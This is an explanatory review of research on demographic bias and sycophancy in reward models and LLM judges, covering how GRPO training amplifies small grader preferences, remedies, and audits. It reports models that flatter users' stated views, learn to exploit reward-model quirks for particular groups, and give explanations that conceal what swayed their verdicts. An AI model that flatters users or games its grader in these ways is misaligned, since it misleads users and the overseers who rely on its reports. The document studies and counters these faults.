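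They also tested education, using biographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues later adapted. Models endorsed more misconceptions from TruthfulQA when the user was "very uneducated" than when the user was "very educated". Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the models weren't publicly available and that the paper gave no scores without a biography. Without those scores, readers can't tell whether the less educated user got worse answers than usual or the more educated user got better ones.

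A user's apparent politics can also affect whether a model answers at all. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, found that ChatGPT was more likely to refuse to argue for a political position when the user seemed likely to disagree with it. Supporting a particular American football team could also change how often it refused, much as a stated ideology did.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined human preference data of the kind used to train assistants and found that human graders were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both human graders and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

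This shows that graders can reward answers whose substance changes with the person asking. The change isn't yet a stereotype, because the answer repeats a view the requester stated. A requester who writes "I think credit card debt is harmless" might get answer D, which leaves the debt unpaid, and a grader that scores agreement highly might reward it. The answer would be bad advice, but it wouldn't rest on an assumption about a group.

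Matching an answer to a user's views becomes stereotyping when the grader or the model has to guess those views. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, political questions produced some of the fewest group differences, but non-binary users still received more liberal answers under some cues. Those users had given their gender but no political opinion. A grader that rewards agreement with the user and sees the same profile would have to rely on its assumptions about what non-binary people think.

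## What happens when models are trained on these scores

A preference too small to notice in one comparison can still shape a model, because training applies it to thousands of answers. To study this for race and gender, Demir and colleagues started with a model that hardly distinguished between the groups and trained it on scores from the reward model in their swap test. They then tried four ways to stop the model they were training from learning to treat the groups differently.

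### How GRPO turns a score into a habit

In GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to one prompt and the reward model scores each of them. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (score − average score of the set) ÷ spread of the scores in the set

The spread is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty helps keep the model close to its starting point, though Demir and colleagues gave it a very low weight (0.001).

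Suppose the model writes two answers to the credit-card question, A with the arithmetic and B without it. The scores below are invented, but they use the average gender effects from the swap test, which were a constant preference of 0.23 for the male prompt and an own-prompt bonus of 0.15.

| Requester | Score of A | Score of B | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 5.23 | 5.13 | +1 | −1 |
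| Woman, no bonus | 5.00 | 4.90 | +1 | −1 |
| Woman, bonus for B | 5.00 | 5.05 | −1 | +1 |

The constant preference lowers both of the woman's scores equally, so it doesn't affect the advantages. The bonus raises only B's score, which turns a loss by 0.10 into a win by 0.05. Training then makes B more likely for women and less likely for men.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when there are two answers, dividing by the spread of their scores keeps only the sign of the difference. A lead of 0.05 therefore counts as much as a lead of 5, although under the Bradley–Terry formula a lead of 0.05 means only a 51% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

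Demir and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt. In a set that large, a narrow lead has little influence if the other scores vary widely. But if all the answers score about the same, dividing by the small spread in scores magnifies trivial differences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left this division out of their method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* because it amplifies noise in the scores.

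Many small pushes add up. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that reaches the best trade-off between high scores and staying close to the starting model. For two answers, their formula gives

odds of B after training = odds of B before training × e^(β × B's lead in score)

where β is the strength of the training. If the model starts by writing A and B equally often, a β of 10 raises B's share to 62% for women and lowers it to 27% for men. At a β of 50, women get B 92% of the time and men less than 1%, even though the reward model's scores are the same as before.

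A developer can produce a similar effect without training by generating several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. With four drafts, the woman gets B 94% of the time, whenever at least one draft is B. The man gets B only if all four are B, which happens 6% of the time. These examples assume that every A gets the same score and so does every B. Real answers vary in quality, so a bonus of 0.15 would have less effect. Shapira and colleagues also show that a trait can increase only slightly if the starting model almost never shows it.

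### What ordinary training did

The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B from the swap test was even-handed but not very helpful. Demir and colleagues trained it for another 1,000 steps on their invariant pairs, where race or gender shouldn't change the advice. They trained on three quarters of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this until they had tested on every pair.

Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful, as measured by the reward model's scores on prompts without demographic content. It also widened the gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, about people of different races and genders. The gap is a difference in log odds, so approving 55% of one group and 50% of another gives a gap of 0.20. The model's accuracy fell on the questions in Wang, Phan and colleagues' benchmark that call for treating groups alike.

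Three LLM judges also rated how evenly the model's open-ended answers treated requesters in substance, tone and assumed capability, and how well the answers avoided unrequested remarks about the requester's group. Ordinary GRPO lowered all four ratings.

The published examples contain more added commentary than simplification. When a user asked how to help a black grandmother choose a Medicare plan, the model said this "requires culturally competent, patient-centered support" and warned about disparities in care. It gave general advice in response to the same question about a white grandmother. When asked what schooling a typical female chef gets, the model said that women excel in areas such as plant-based cuisine and cited a study on mentorship. It remarked that an assignment for a male student suited careers in technology, while the one for a female student offered a chance to show creativity.

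Demir and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned which answers the reward model scores highly. They scored both groups' answers under each group's prompt, after swapping words such as "he" and "she". Before training, answers written for the group in the prompt scored almost the same as answers written for the other group. After ordinary GRPO, the first set scored clearly higher. The model had learned to write answers that the reward model scores higher only when the prompt names the group they were written for.

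One benchmark, BBQ, gave the opposite result. It includes multiple-choice questions with too little information to answer, where a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype. Every trained model, including the one from ordinary GRPO, showed less bias on these questions than the starting model. Demir and colleagues conclude that forced-choice tests can miss bias in open-ended answers. But DiscrimEval is also a forced-choice test, and its gap widened, so the format can't fully explain the conflicting results.

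Some of the wider DiscrimEval gap might come from the model becoming more decisive. Li and colleagues note that this late stage of training tends to concentrate a model's output on fewer answers. If training doubled all the model's log odds, the gap between groups would double too, even if the model relied no more on race or gender than before. The ratings of the open-ended answers are better evidence of amplification, because becoming more decisive wouldn't by itself make the model add comments about black grandmothers.

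More helpful answers may also contain more information, which gives two answers more places to differ. That can't explain the whole decline in the ratings, because all four remedies achieved higher ratings than ordinary GRPO at about the same helpfulness.

### Matching the wording

The most direct remedy, *response matching*, penalizes the model at every point in an answer where its probabilities for the possible next words differ between the two prompts of a pair. This is stricter than necessary because it also penalizes harmless differences in names and pronouns.

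Response matching did well on the forced-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers. In one example, a white user and a Black user each asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model advised both to make a budget, set up automatic transfers and build an emergency fund. It also told the Black user about Black-led institutions, and that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster than those who don't.

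Such phrases may survive because the method compares next-word probabilities after the same opening text. Once an answer has started a sentence about Black-led banks, the model may continue it in much the same way under either prompt, so the penalty for the rest of the sentence is small. In the savings example, the average difference in next-word probabilities was 0.005, on a scale where 0 means identical, while the difference between the finished answers was 0.28.

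### Swapping words and averaging scores

Two of the other remedies use the word-swapping program from the swap test to rewrite an answer for the other group. The program makes all the replacements at once, so "men and women" becomes "women and men" instead of "women and women". Because "her" can correspond to "him" or "his", the program checks the neighbouring words, so "I gave her the report" becomes "I gave him the report" and "her manager" becomes "his manager". Running the program twice restores the original text.

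The program leaves quotations alone, along with phrases such as "Black Friday" and "White House". It doesn't change names or less obvious cues, and it swaps words about everyone in the answer, not just the person in the prompt. A language model could handle these cases better, but the program has to run on every answer during training, and a language model would be slow and might add demographic changes of its own.

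*Reward symmetrization* scores each answer under its own prompt, scores the word-swapped version under the other prompt, and trains on the average. In the credit-card example, neither answer contains words to swap. A scores 5.00 for the woman and 5.23 for the man, an average of 5.115, while B scores 5.05 and 5.13, an average of 5.09. A now scores slightly higher for both requesters, so the bonus no longer trains the model to treat them differently.

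The model trained this way relied less on stereotypes and varied its tone and substance less, but it added whole paragraphs about the requester's group. For example, it told a woman with a mortgage question that women often prefer fixed rates. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts. After the gender is swapped, the remark becomes a claim that men often prefer fixed rates, and the reward model may score that just as highly.

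Averaging also hides large disagreements. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

Reward symmetrization helps show what caused the amplification. It uses the same starting model, prompts and reward model as ordinary GRPO and changes only how the scores are combined. If the reward model's reaction to the demographic cue had not contributed to the amplification, averaging it out should have made little difference.

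### Comparing answers under one prompt

*Reward expectation matching* penalizes a difference between the average scores of the two groups' answers:

penalty = ½ × (average score for women − average score for men)²

Scores given under different prompts are not on the same scale. Suppose everyone gets answer A, and it scores an average of 5.00 for women and 5.23 for men. Training can remove that difference only by giving women answers that score higher or men answers that score lower, so a correction meant to produce equal treatment could create unequal treatment. In practice, the model still changed the substance of its advice between groups and added remarks about identity and diversity for only one group.

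The same problem affects a definition in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025), which calls a reward model fair if its average score is about equal for every social group. Each group also has its own prompts in that paper, so a difference in averages could come from the prompts as well as the scale.

*Transformed reward expectation matching* removes the scale problem by scoring both groups' answers under the same prompt. W stands for the answers written for women, M for those written for men, and an asterisk marks answers after the word swap:

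penalty = ½ × [ r(woman, W) − r(woman, M*) ]² + ½ × [ r(man, M) − r(man, W*) ]²

Each r is an average score. Anything the reward model adds to all scores under the man's prompt raises r(man, M) and r(man, W*) equally, so it cancels. If women get B and men get A, the bracketed differences are 0.05 and 0.10, and the penalty is about 0.006. If everyone gets A, the penalty is zero.

The penalty is also zero if everyone gets B. It encourages consistency, but the model still depends on the ordinary scores to learn which answer is better. It does not check content directly, since two quite different answers can earn the same score.

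The judges rated this version highest. The table shows their scores out of 100 for the three examples above, each the lower of the two scores in the pair.

| Question | Ordinary GRPO | Transformed version |
|---|---|---|
| A Medicare plan for a black or white grandmother | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| The schooling of a male or female chef | 60.9 | 92.2 |
| An assignment for a male or female student | 85.9 | 100.0 |

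Demir and colleagues picked these examples, so the size of the improvement may not be typical. The remaining faults were mostly disclaimers and unrequested comments, such as a note that the path is the same for a chef of any gender.

### How much of the habit remained

All four remedies slowed the growth of bias, but the model still ended up more biased than before training under each of them. With the best remedy, the transformed version, each group's own answers scored between 0.41 and 0.97 higher than the word-swapped answers written for the other group. Averaged over the two groups in a pair, that difference measures the same thing as the own-prompt bonus, which was 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender before training, so the bonus grew several times over. Part of the increase may come from swapped text that reads oddly, because the earlier figures left out answers that the program would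 have altered.

A stronger penalty wasn't a simple solution. Doubling its weight narrowed the DiscrimEval gap but reduced helpfulness and the judges' ratings.

A remedy that makes answers more alike might also stop a model from using demographic facts that matter. To test this, Demir and colleagues added questions where the group is relevant and questions that mention no group, and applied the remedies only to the invariant pairs. On questions where the group is relevant, the judges' ratings fell under ordinary GRPO, mainly for tone and how sensibly the answer used the information, but stayed near their starting level with the remedies. The transformed version gave fewer correct answers to multiple-choice questions that require distinguishing between groups, and the DiscrimEval gap grew as much as under ordinary GRPO.

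In this mixed training, the rating for assumed capability stayed close to its maximum under every method. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training on such scores teaches a model to change its tone and comment on the requester's group than that it teaches a model to simplify its answers, as answer B does.

The judges could see which group each prompt named and what the alternative was. OpenAI's rater overreported harmful stereotypes when it had similar information, so these ratings may exaggerate the amount of bias. Comparisons between methods should be less affected because the same judges rated them all. The result depends on one small model and one reward model. Other reward models respond to demographic cues in other directions, so training on their scores could produce different behavior. There seems to be no comparable training experiment for age, nationality, education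 or politics.

### When an LLM judge gives the scores

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM judge's instructions can similarly affect how sycophantic a model becomes when trained on the judge's scores. They selected 20 values that might lead a judge to favour agreement with the user, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using judges whose scoring guides either emphasized or suppressed each value.

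After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement, meaning failure to challenge a claim that needed correcting, was 2.95 percentage points higher in models trained with emphasized values than in those trained with suppressed ones. The effect is modest, given that the researchers chose the values to produce it. Values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for the source of such habits in human preference data. In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference involved claims that deserved agreement. Shapira and colleagues trace amplified sycophancy to bias in people's ratings. Judging by these margins, that bias often seems small, but a small preference can grow in training, as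 the credit-card example shows.

### Building fairness into the reward model

A developer can also try to build a fairer reward model instead of correcting the scores during training. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) add a fairness penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. They prove that, under their assumptions, a model trained on the resulting reward model's scores is no less fair than one trained on ordinary scores, apart from a small margin of error.

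Choi and colleagues tested the approach with three small models. On BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, the bias score of Gemma-2-2B fell from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the definition of fairness. The other two models improved less. Some of the improvement could come from the preference data, because the comparison was with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on the same data without the penalty. The researchers used the reward models only to pick options or rank finished answers and didn't train a model on the scores, so the experiments don't test the guarantee that matters most here.

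Their definitions also address a different problem, since they require a reward model to match people's choices about equally well for each group. If annotators usually chose B for women and A for men, a reward model that learned both habits equally well could meet this requirement and still reward leaving out the arithmetic when the requester is a woman. Choi and colleagues also let developers treat age or education as an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer. That makes sense for lessons suited to a child, but it doesn't protect an adult who left school at sixteen and wants the figures.

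### Training for different preferences on purpose

Other researchers want models to learn different answers for different people. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO favours common preferences and suppresses rare ones. Their version, developed at Apple, compares each score with the average past score for users with similar preferences, instead of with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. This raised a model's accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8% at predicting which of four films a user would watch next.

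If a developer used women and men as the preference groups, comparing scores with each group's average would remove the constant shift but leave the bonus for B. Training would then reinforce the reward model's assumptions about what women like. For the film test, the Apple team clustered users by their profiles, so the result doesn't show whether grouping by gender alone would have been useful.

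Ma and colleagues found that adding a profile to the prompt of existing reward models made them less accurate, because they had learned to score answers without profiles. They recommend training specialized models instead. However, *PAFO* (2026) found that personalized reward models were less accurate for users with uncommon preferences. Its method improved accuracy for those users without reducing it for the majority.

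*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that infers a user's preferences from a few of their own choices between answers, without using group labels. A woman who repeatedly picked answers with figures could get more answers with figures, regardless of what the reward model has learned about women in general.

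## Testing and correcting a grader

A developer can check whether a grader rewards stereotyped answers before relying on its scores. The audit described here uses two answers, because scoring a single answer under two profiles isn't enough to tell. It also requires deciding whether the requester's group matters to the request. The developer can use the same measurements to check whether a remedy works and how much useful tailoring it removes.

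### Measuring the change in preference

The developer first collects requests and labels each one invariant or dependent, as Demir and colleagues do, before anyone sees a score. Two people should label each request separately, and anyone who calls it dependent should name the content that would differ.

For an invariant request, the developer writes a neutral answer and a second answer with one change that a stereotype would suggest. In the credit-card example, the neutral answer is A, which includes the arithmetic, and the second is B, which omits it. For a dependent request, the second answer instead adds the content that the label names.

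The credit-card question is invariant for gender but arguably dependent for age. Clearing the card takes about 18 months. If both requesters then save €200 a month until they retire at 67, the 24-year-old would pay in almost €100,000 over more than 41 years, and the 61-year-old about €10,800 over four and a half years. Answer E repeats answer A and adds that these payments won't build much of a pension by 67, so the requester should check what pension they already have and consider working longer.

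The grader then scores both answers under both profiles, which are otherwise identical. The scores in this table are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Profile | Answers compared | Score of A | Score of the other answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | A and B | 80 | 66 | −14 |
| Woman | A and B | 78 | 74 | −4 |
| Age 24 | A and E | 80 | 68 | −12 |
| Age 61 | A and E | 70 | 82 | +12 |

The change in preference is the second gap minus the first. For gender, the preference shifts by −4 − (−14) = 10 points towards the answer without arithmetic. For age, it shifts by 12 − (−12) = 24 points towards the answer about retirement. B is shorter than A, and some judges favour longer answers, but a fixed preference for length affects both gaps equally, so the subtraction removes it.

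Next, the developer asks real members of each group which answer they would want for themselves. Suppose men's ratings give a gap of −12 and women's a gap of −11. The real change is 1 point, so the grader's change of 10 points exaggerates the difference by 9. Suppose younger and older raters give gaps of −10 and +12, a change of 22 points, which is close to the grader's 24. The grader's larger change is the justified one, so the size of a change isn't enough to identify a stereotype.

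Hiding the profile from the grader would be a mistake in the age test. Without the requester's age, the grader might score answer A at 79 and answer E at 71 for everyone. It would then choose A for the 61-year-old, who needs the warning in E.

The group's ratings don't replace the label. Even if the women's gap had been −2, so that the real change matched the grader's 10 points, that average would not be a reason to withhold the figures from this requester.

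A test also needs more than one request. Suppose the grader's change averages 10 points over 100 invariant requests, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The margin of error is about 1.96 × 30 / √100, or 6 points, so the true average is probably between 4 and 16. With only 25 requests, the margin would be 12 points, and the 10-point average could be due to chance. The developer should also run a comparison with a trivial difference, such as two favourite colours, because some models react to those too.

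The audit reports the average change in score separately for invariant and dependent requests. The change should be near zero for invariant requests and close to the change in people's own ratings for dependent ones. A grader that ignores every profile does perfectly on the invariant requests but fails on the dependent ones.

Some graders may easily pass a test for social bias. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an automated search for biases that affect judges' verdicts. In one experiment, the search started from a list of social biases, including gender and racial stereotypes, and found almost no social biases in three small judges. This is a reason not to assume that every judge stereotypes, but one round on three small models is weak evidence about a different judge that sees a profile.

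### Why the judge's explanation isn't enough

*The Judge Who Never Admits* shows why reading the judge's reasons for mentions of the requester's group, though easier, can miss bias or suggest bias where there is none. Six older LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, choosing one answer from each pair and briefly explaining the choice. A sentence after the answers described each one's supposed author, and the researchers swapped these descriptions to see whether the choice changed.

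Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 29 percentage points more often when its author was labelled old and the other author young than when the labels were reversed. None of the six judges' explanations of their choices mentioned age. Qwen3-235B's choices moved by 74 points towards stories by "educated" authors, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education.

Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for the factual answers, although swapping the labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Someone who read only the explanations would have suspected a large ethnic bias and missed the age bias. The judges never mentioned gender, which shifted their choices by no more than 6 points.

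These labels described the author, so the effect sizes don't carry over to a requester's profile. For the factual answers, the instructions asked the judges to consider correctness and clarity, so a brief explanation may leave out age because it repeats those criteria, not because the judge is concealing age's influence. Such explanations are still a problem for an audit. A judge that picks answer B for a woman can truthfully explain that B is "clear and easy to follow" without revealing whether it would have picked B for a man.

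Asking a model to check itself for stereotypes has a similar weakness. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for personal content, such as a gift suggestion or a description of the user's apartment. Each model then identified which of its own claims about the user lacked support, and a separate judge, Claude Opus 4.7, checked the same claims.

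Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, while the judge flagged 49% of them, the highest. Across the 12 models, those that flagged fewer of their own claims tended to have more flagged by the judge (a rank correlation of −0.60, though with so few models the true value could be around zero). The self-checks were better at picking out a model's own worst responses than at comparing models, so a developer could use them to choose which verdicts to review, but not to decide which of two graders stereotypes less.

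### Hiding some or all of the profile

Leaving out the profile removes its influence, though a name or dialect in the request can still reveal the requester's group. But without the profile, the grader can't credit warranted tailoring that depends on it, including answer E. Leaving it out can also be dangerous. In the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, the judge passed advice without seeing the clients' profiles, but rated that advice as risky once it saw the profiles of the most vulnerable clients.

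Another option is to show the grader only the facts about the requester that matter to the request. LLM judges tend to treat too many facts as relevant, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on human decisions about relevance. Its precision, the share of the facts it selected that people considered relevant, rose from 0.267 to 0.611, but its recall, the share of the relevant facts it selected, fell from 0.942 to 0.674.

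If 175 of 1,000 facts were relevant, roughly the proportion that the reported accuracy implies, the model would select about 165 relevant facts and 450 irrelevant ones before training. After training, it would select about 118 relevant facts and 75 irrelevant ones. The judge would receive far fewer irrelevant facts but miss about 47 more of the facts that people thought should affect the answer.

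Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which facts the filter removes. Removing a hobby might make an answer slightly less personal, but removing "has high blood pressure" could lead the judge to reward harmful advice about coffee. A developer could therefore always show the judge health conditions and apply the filter only to other facts.

Even a perfect filter wouldn't stop a judge from misusing a relevant fact. Once the judge sees "61", it can correctly score answer E above A and still give answer B extra credit based on the assumption that older people dislike figures. For each attribute, the audit should therefore include both answers whose scores the attribute should affect and answers whose scores it shouldn't.

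Developers could also ask the judge to decide whether it needs the profile. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried this with models that answer questions. Before answering, each model had to consider whether the user's profile and past conversations were necessary. The researchers measured how well the model avoided irrelevant personal references and what share of the options useful to that user appeared in its answer.

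| Model | Avoiding irrelevant references, before and after | Useful options included, before and after | Useful options with no user information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 91.0 | 30.6 → 38.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 → 100.0 | 39.1 → 45.4 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 36.3 | 71.3 |

All figures are on a scale from 0 to 100. The extra step removed most of the visible references, but the models still left out many options they would have given an unknown user. If judges behave similarly, this step might stop them from rewarding "as a woman, you may prefer…" but not from accepting an answer that omits the arithmetic without saying so. The step didn't cause these three models to drop useful options, though the researchers didn't test whether it made a judge overlook facts that mattered.

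### Checking claims about the requester

A different approach leaves the profile visible but requires evidence for any claim an answer makes about the person. Sun and colleagues sort these claims into four types. A *grounded* claim repeats something the user said, and a *reasonable* one follows from it in a single common-sense step. A *stereotype* is an assumption based on the person's group or occupation rather than on evidence about them, and a *fabricated* claim has no basis.

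The judge classifies each claim using only what the user revealed. A correct guess still counts as unsupported, because nothing the user revealed supports it. On a sample of 400 claims, a person who hadn't seen the judge's labels chose the same type 90% of the time. This suggests the check is workable, although only one person did the comparison.

Sun and colleagues classified 31% of the models' claims as fabrications and 11% as stereotypes, so about 42% were unsupported. About a quarter were grounded, and another third were reasonable. A grader that accepted both grounded and reasonable claims would leave about 58% of the claims untouched. This suggests that eliminating unsupported inference would remove less than Sun and colleagues think when they argue, from the small share of grounded claims, that it would mean eliminating personalization.

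The drawback of strict checking is greatest when a group difference is informative but the individual fact is unknown. If the profile lists only "woman", a strict checker might reject "you probably lose iron through your periods", but it should accept "if you have periods, you probably lose iron through them", which doesn't assume that she has periods.

This check can't catch answer B, because leaving out the arithmetic makes no claim about the requester. It works best against remarks such as "since you may find figures confusing".

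The profile also needs checking, since a grader can't tell that an entry is false by comparing an answer with it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to find facts that a user's conversations didn't properly support. It caught 93% of the problematic facts, but about 41% of the facts it flagged were fine. Deleting every flagged fact would have protected the judge from errors but lost much more useful information, so the researchers sent flagged facts back for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

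### Separate scoring guides

An LLM judge can also use different instructions for different requests. Demir and colleagues wrote one scoring guide for invariant requests and another for dependent ones. Under the invariant guide, the judge first reports whether its assessment would change if the same request came from a member of the other group. It then scores the answer from 0 to 4 on each criterion, such as substance or tone. An answer that relies on a stereotype gets at most 1 for substance. An answer that shifts its tone or assumes the requester is less capable, without an outright stereotype, gets at most 2 on that criterion.

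Under the dependent guide, an answer loses points for being generic, avoiding the question, refusing without reason, or replacing relevant information with a stereotype. For the iron question, an answer that explains a woman's higher risk would score better under this guide, but the same explanation might count as unrequested commentary under the invariant guide.

The guides therefore prevent little warranted tailoring if the labels are right, but quite a lot if they're wrong. Many requests also combine both types. For a 61-year-old with credit card debt, the advice on saving should depend on age but the wording shouldn't. A developer could handle this by labelling each criterion separately, marking substance as dependent and tone as invariant.

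The imagined swap is less convincing than a real one because the judge has to predict its own behaviour, and judges' explanations are a poor guide to what affects their verdicts. OpenAI's rater contradicted itself when the researchers swapped the labels on two replies. Running the judge again with the other profile takes one more query and shows whether the assessment changes. Demir and colleagues don't compare scores with and without the imagined swap, so its effect is unknown.

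Their three judges also agreed only modestly. All three gave the same score in 65% to 81% of cases, but agreement beyond chance was 0.26 to 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is partly because most answers to invariant requests scored near the maximum, which makes agreement by chance likely. Averaging over many requests reduces the noise, but a single score is too noisy to justify rejecting an individual answer.

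### Retraining the grader

Reward models don't follow scoring guides, so a developer has to change their training. Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each example in their preference data, keeping the original human choice, and put randomly chosen prefixes, such as "I am a woman", before the two answers in each copy. "I am a woman" then appeared about as often on rejected answers as on preferred ones, so it no longer helped the reward model predict people's choices.

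Training Llama 2 7B with gender prefixes greatly reduced their effect on accuracy, and the model no longer clearly favoured women's prefixes over men's. Accuracy on the original data hardly changed. Training with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, but by less. As a side effect, the model strongly favoured answers with no prefix. A reward model trained this way might mark down any answer that opens with a personal statement, even a useful one.

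The prefixes were part of the answers, so to correct for the requester's profile, a developer would have to put random profiles in the prompt instead. That would teach the reward model that the profile never affects which answer is better. Kumar and colleagues make the corresponding assumption about their prefixes, which is reasonable for "I am a man" at the start of legal advice. The assumption is false for the iron question, and the reward model would learn to score the two answers the same way for men and women. To avoid this, the developer would add random profiles only to invariant requests and keep accurate profiles, with ratings from suitable people, for dependent ones.

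*Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026) applies a related idea to models that rate teachers' lessons from classroom transcripts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. According to Demir and colleagues, the preferred output is the model's own reasoning from a prompt without the irrelevant information. For the credit-card question, a judge would compare A and B using a prompt that omits the requester's gender, then be trained to prefer that reasoning when the prompt includes the gender.

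The method needs no new human ratings, but it assumes that the model judges well without the information. If a judge already undervalues arithmetic for everyone, training will preserve that fault. The method also has the same drawback as random profiles when someone wrongly treats a relevant fact as irrelevant. For example, a judge trained to reproduce its verdict from a prompt without the requester's age would choose answer A over E for the 61-year-old.

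Correcting a model's bias on one attribute can change its bias on others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), researchers used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models, then tested nine attributes with BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Results improved overall, but the training also had side effects on attributes it hadn't targeted. The models were answering questions, not grading, but the result is a good reason to repeat the audit for age, nationality and education after correcting a grader for gender.

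### Randomizing preferences

Spohn and colleagues leave the judge as it is and use the random preferences in their benchmark to cancel its biases. Each simulated user has traits, such as being enthusiastic, which the list a records as +1, −1 or 0. A random table, C, turns these traits into preferences for styles, such as persuasive writing:

p = C a

reward = p₁J₁(y) + p₂J₂(y) + … + p_M J_M(y)

Here J₁(y) is the judge's score for how strongly answer y shows the first style, and p₁ is how much the user likes or dislikes that style. Spohn and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge's biases. The proof assumes that every entry in C averages zero and that C is independent of the user's traits, the request and the answer.

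Suppose an enthusiastic user likes persuasive answers in half the runs (+1) and dislikes them in the other half (−1). An answer deserves 5 for persuasiveness, but the judge gives it 8. The reward is +8 in half the runs and −8 in the other half, so it averages zero, as it would with the correct score of 5.

The theorem doesn't cover a model that has learned the user's preferences from feedback, since its answers depend on C. Suppose the model writes persuasively when the user likes that and plainly when the user doesn't. A judge that scores these answers 8 and 2 gives an average reward of (8 − 2)/2 = 3. A judge that is less sensitive to the difference and scores them 6 and 5 gives 0.5. The judge's bias can therefore still affect which personalization method appears to work best. The guarantee also holds only on average over all possible tables, and the experiments used ten, so some bias could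 remain by chance.

The theorem also doesn't make a judge fair to real requesters, whose preferences don't reverse from one run to the next. A judge that favours answer B for women will do so every time, so its bias won't cancel out. The benchmark covers only style, and its links are deliberately random, so a model gains nothing there from knowing something true about a group, such as that a 61-year-old has few years left to save.
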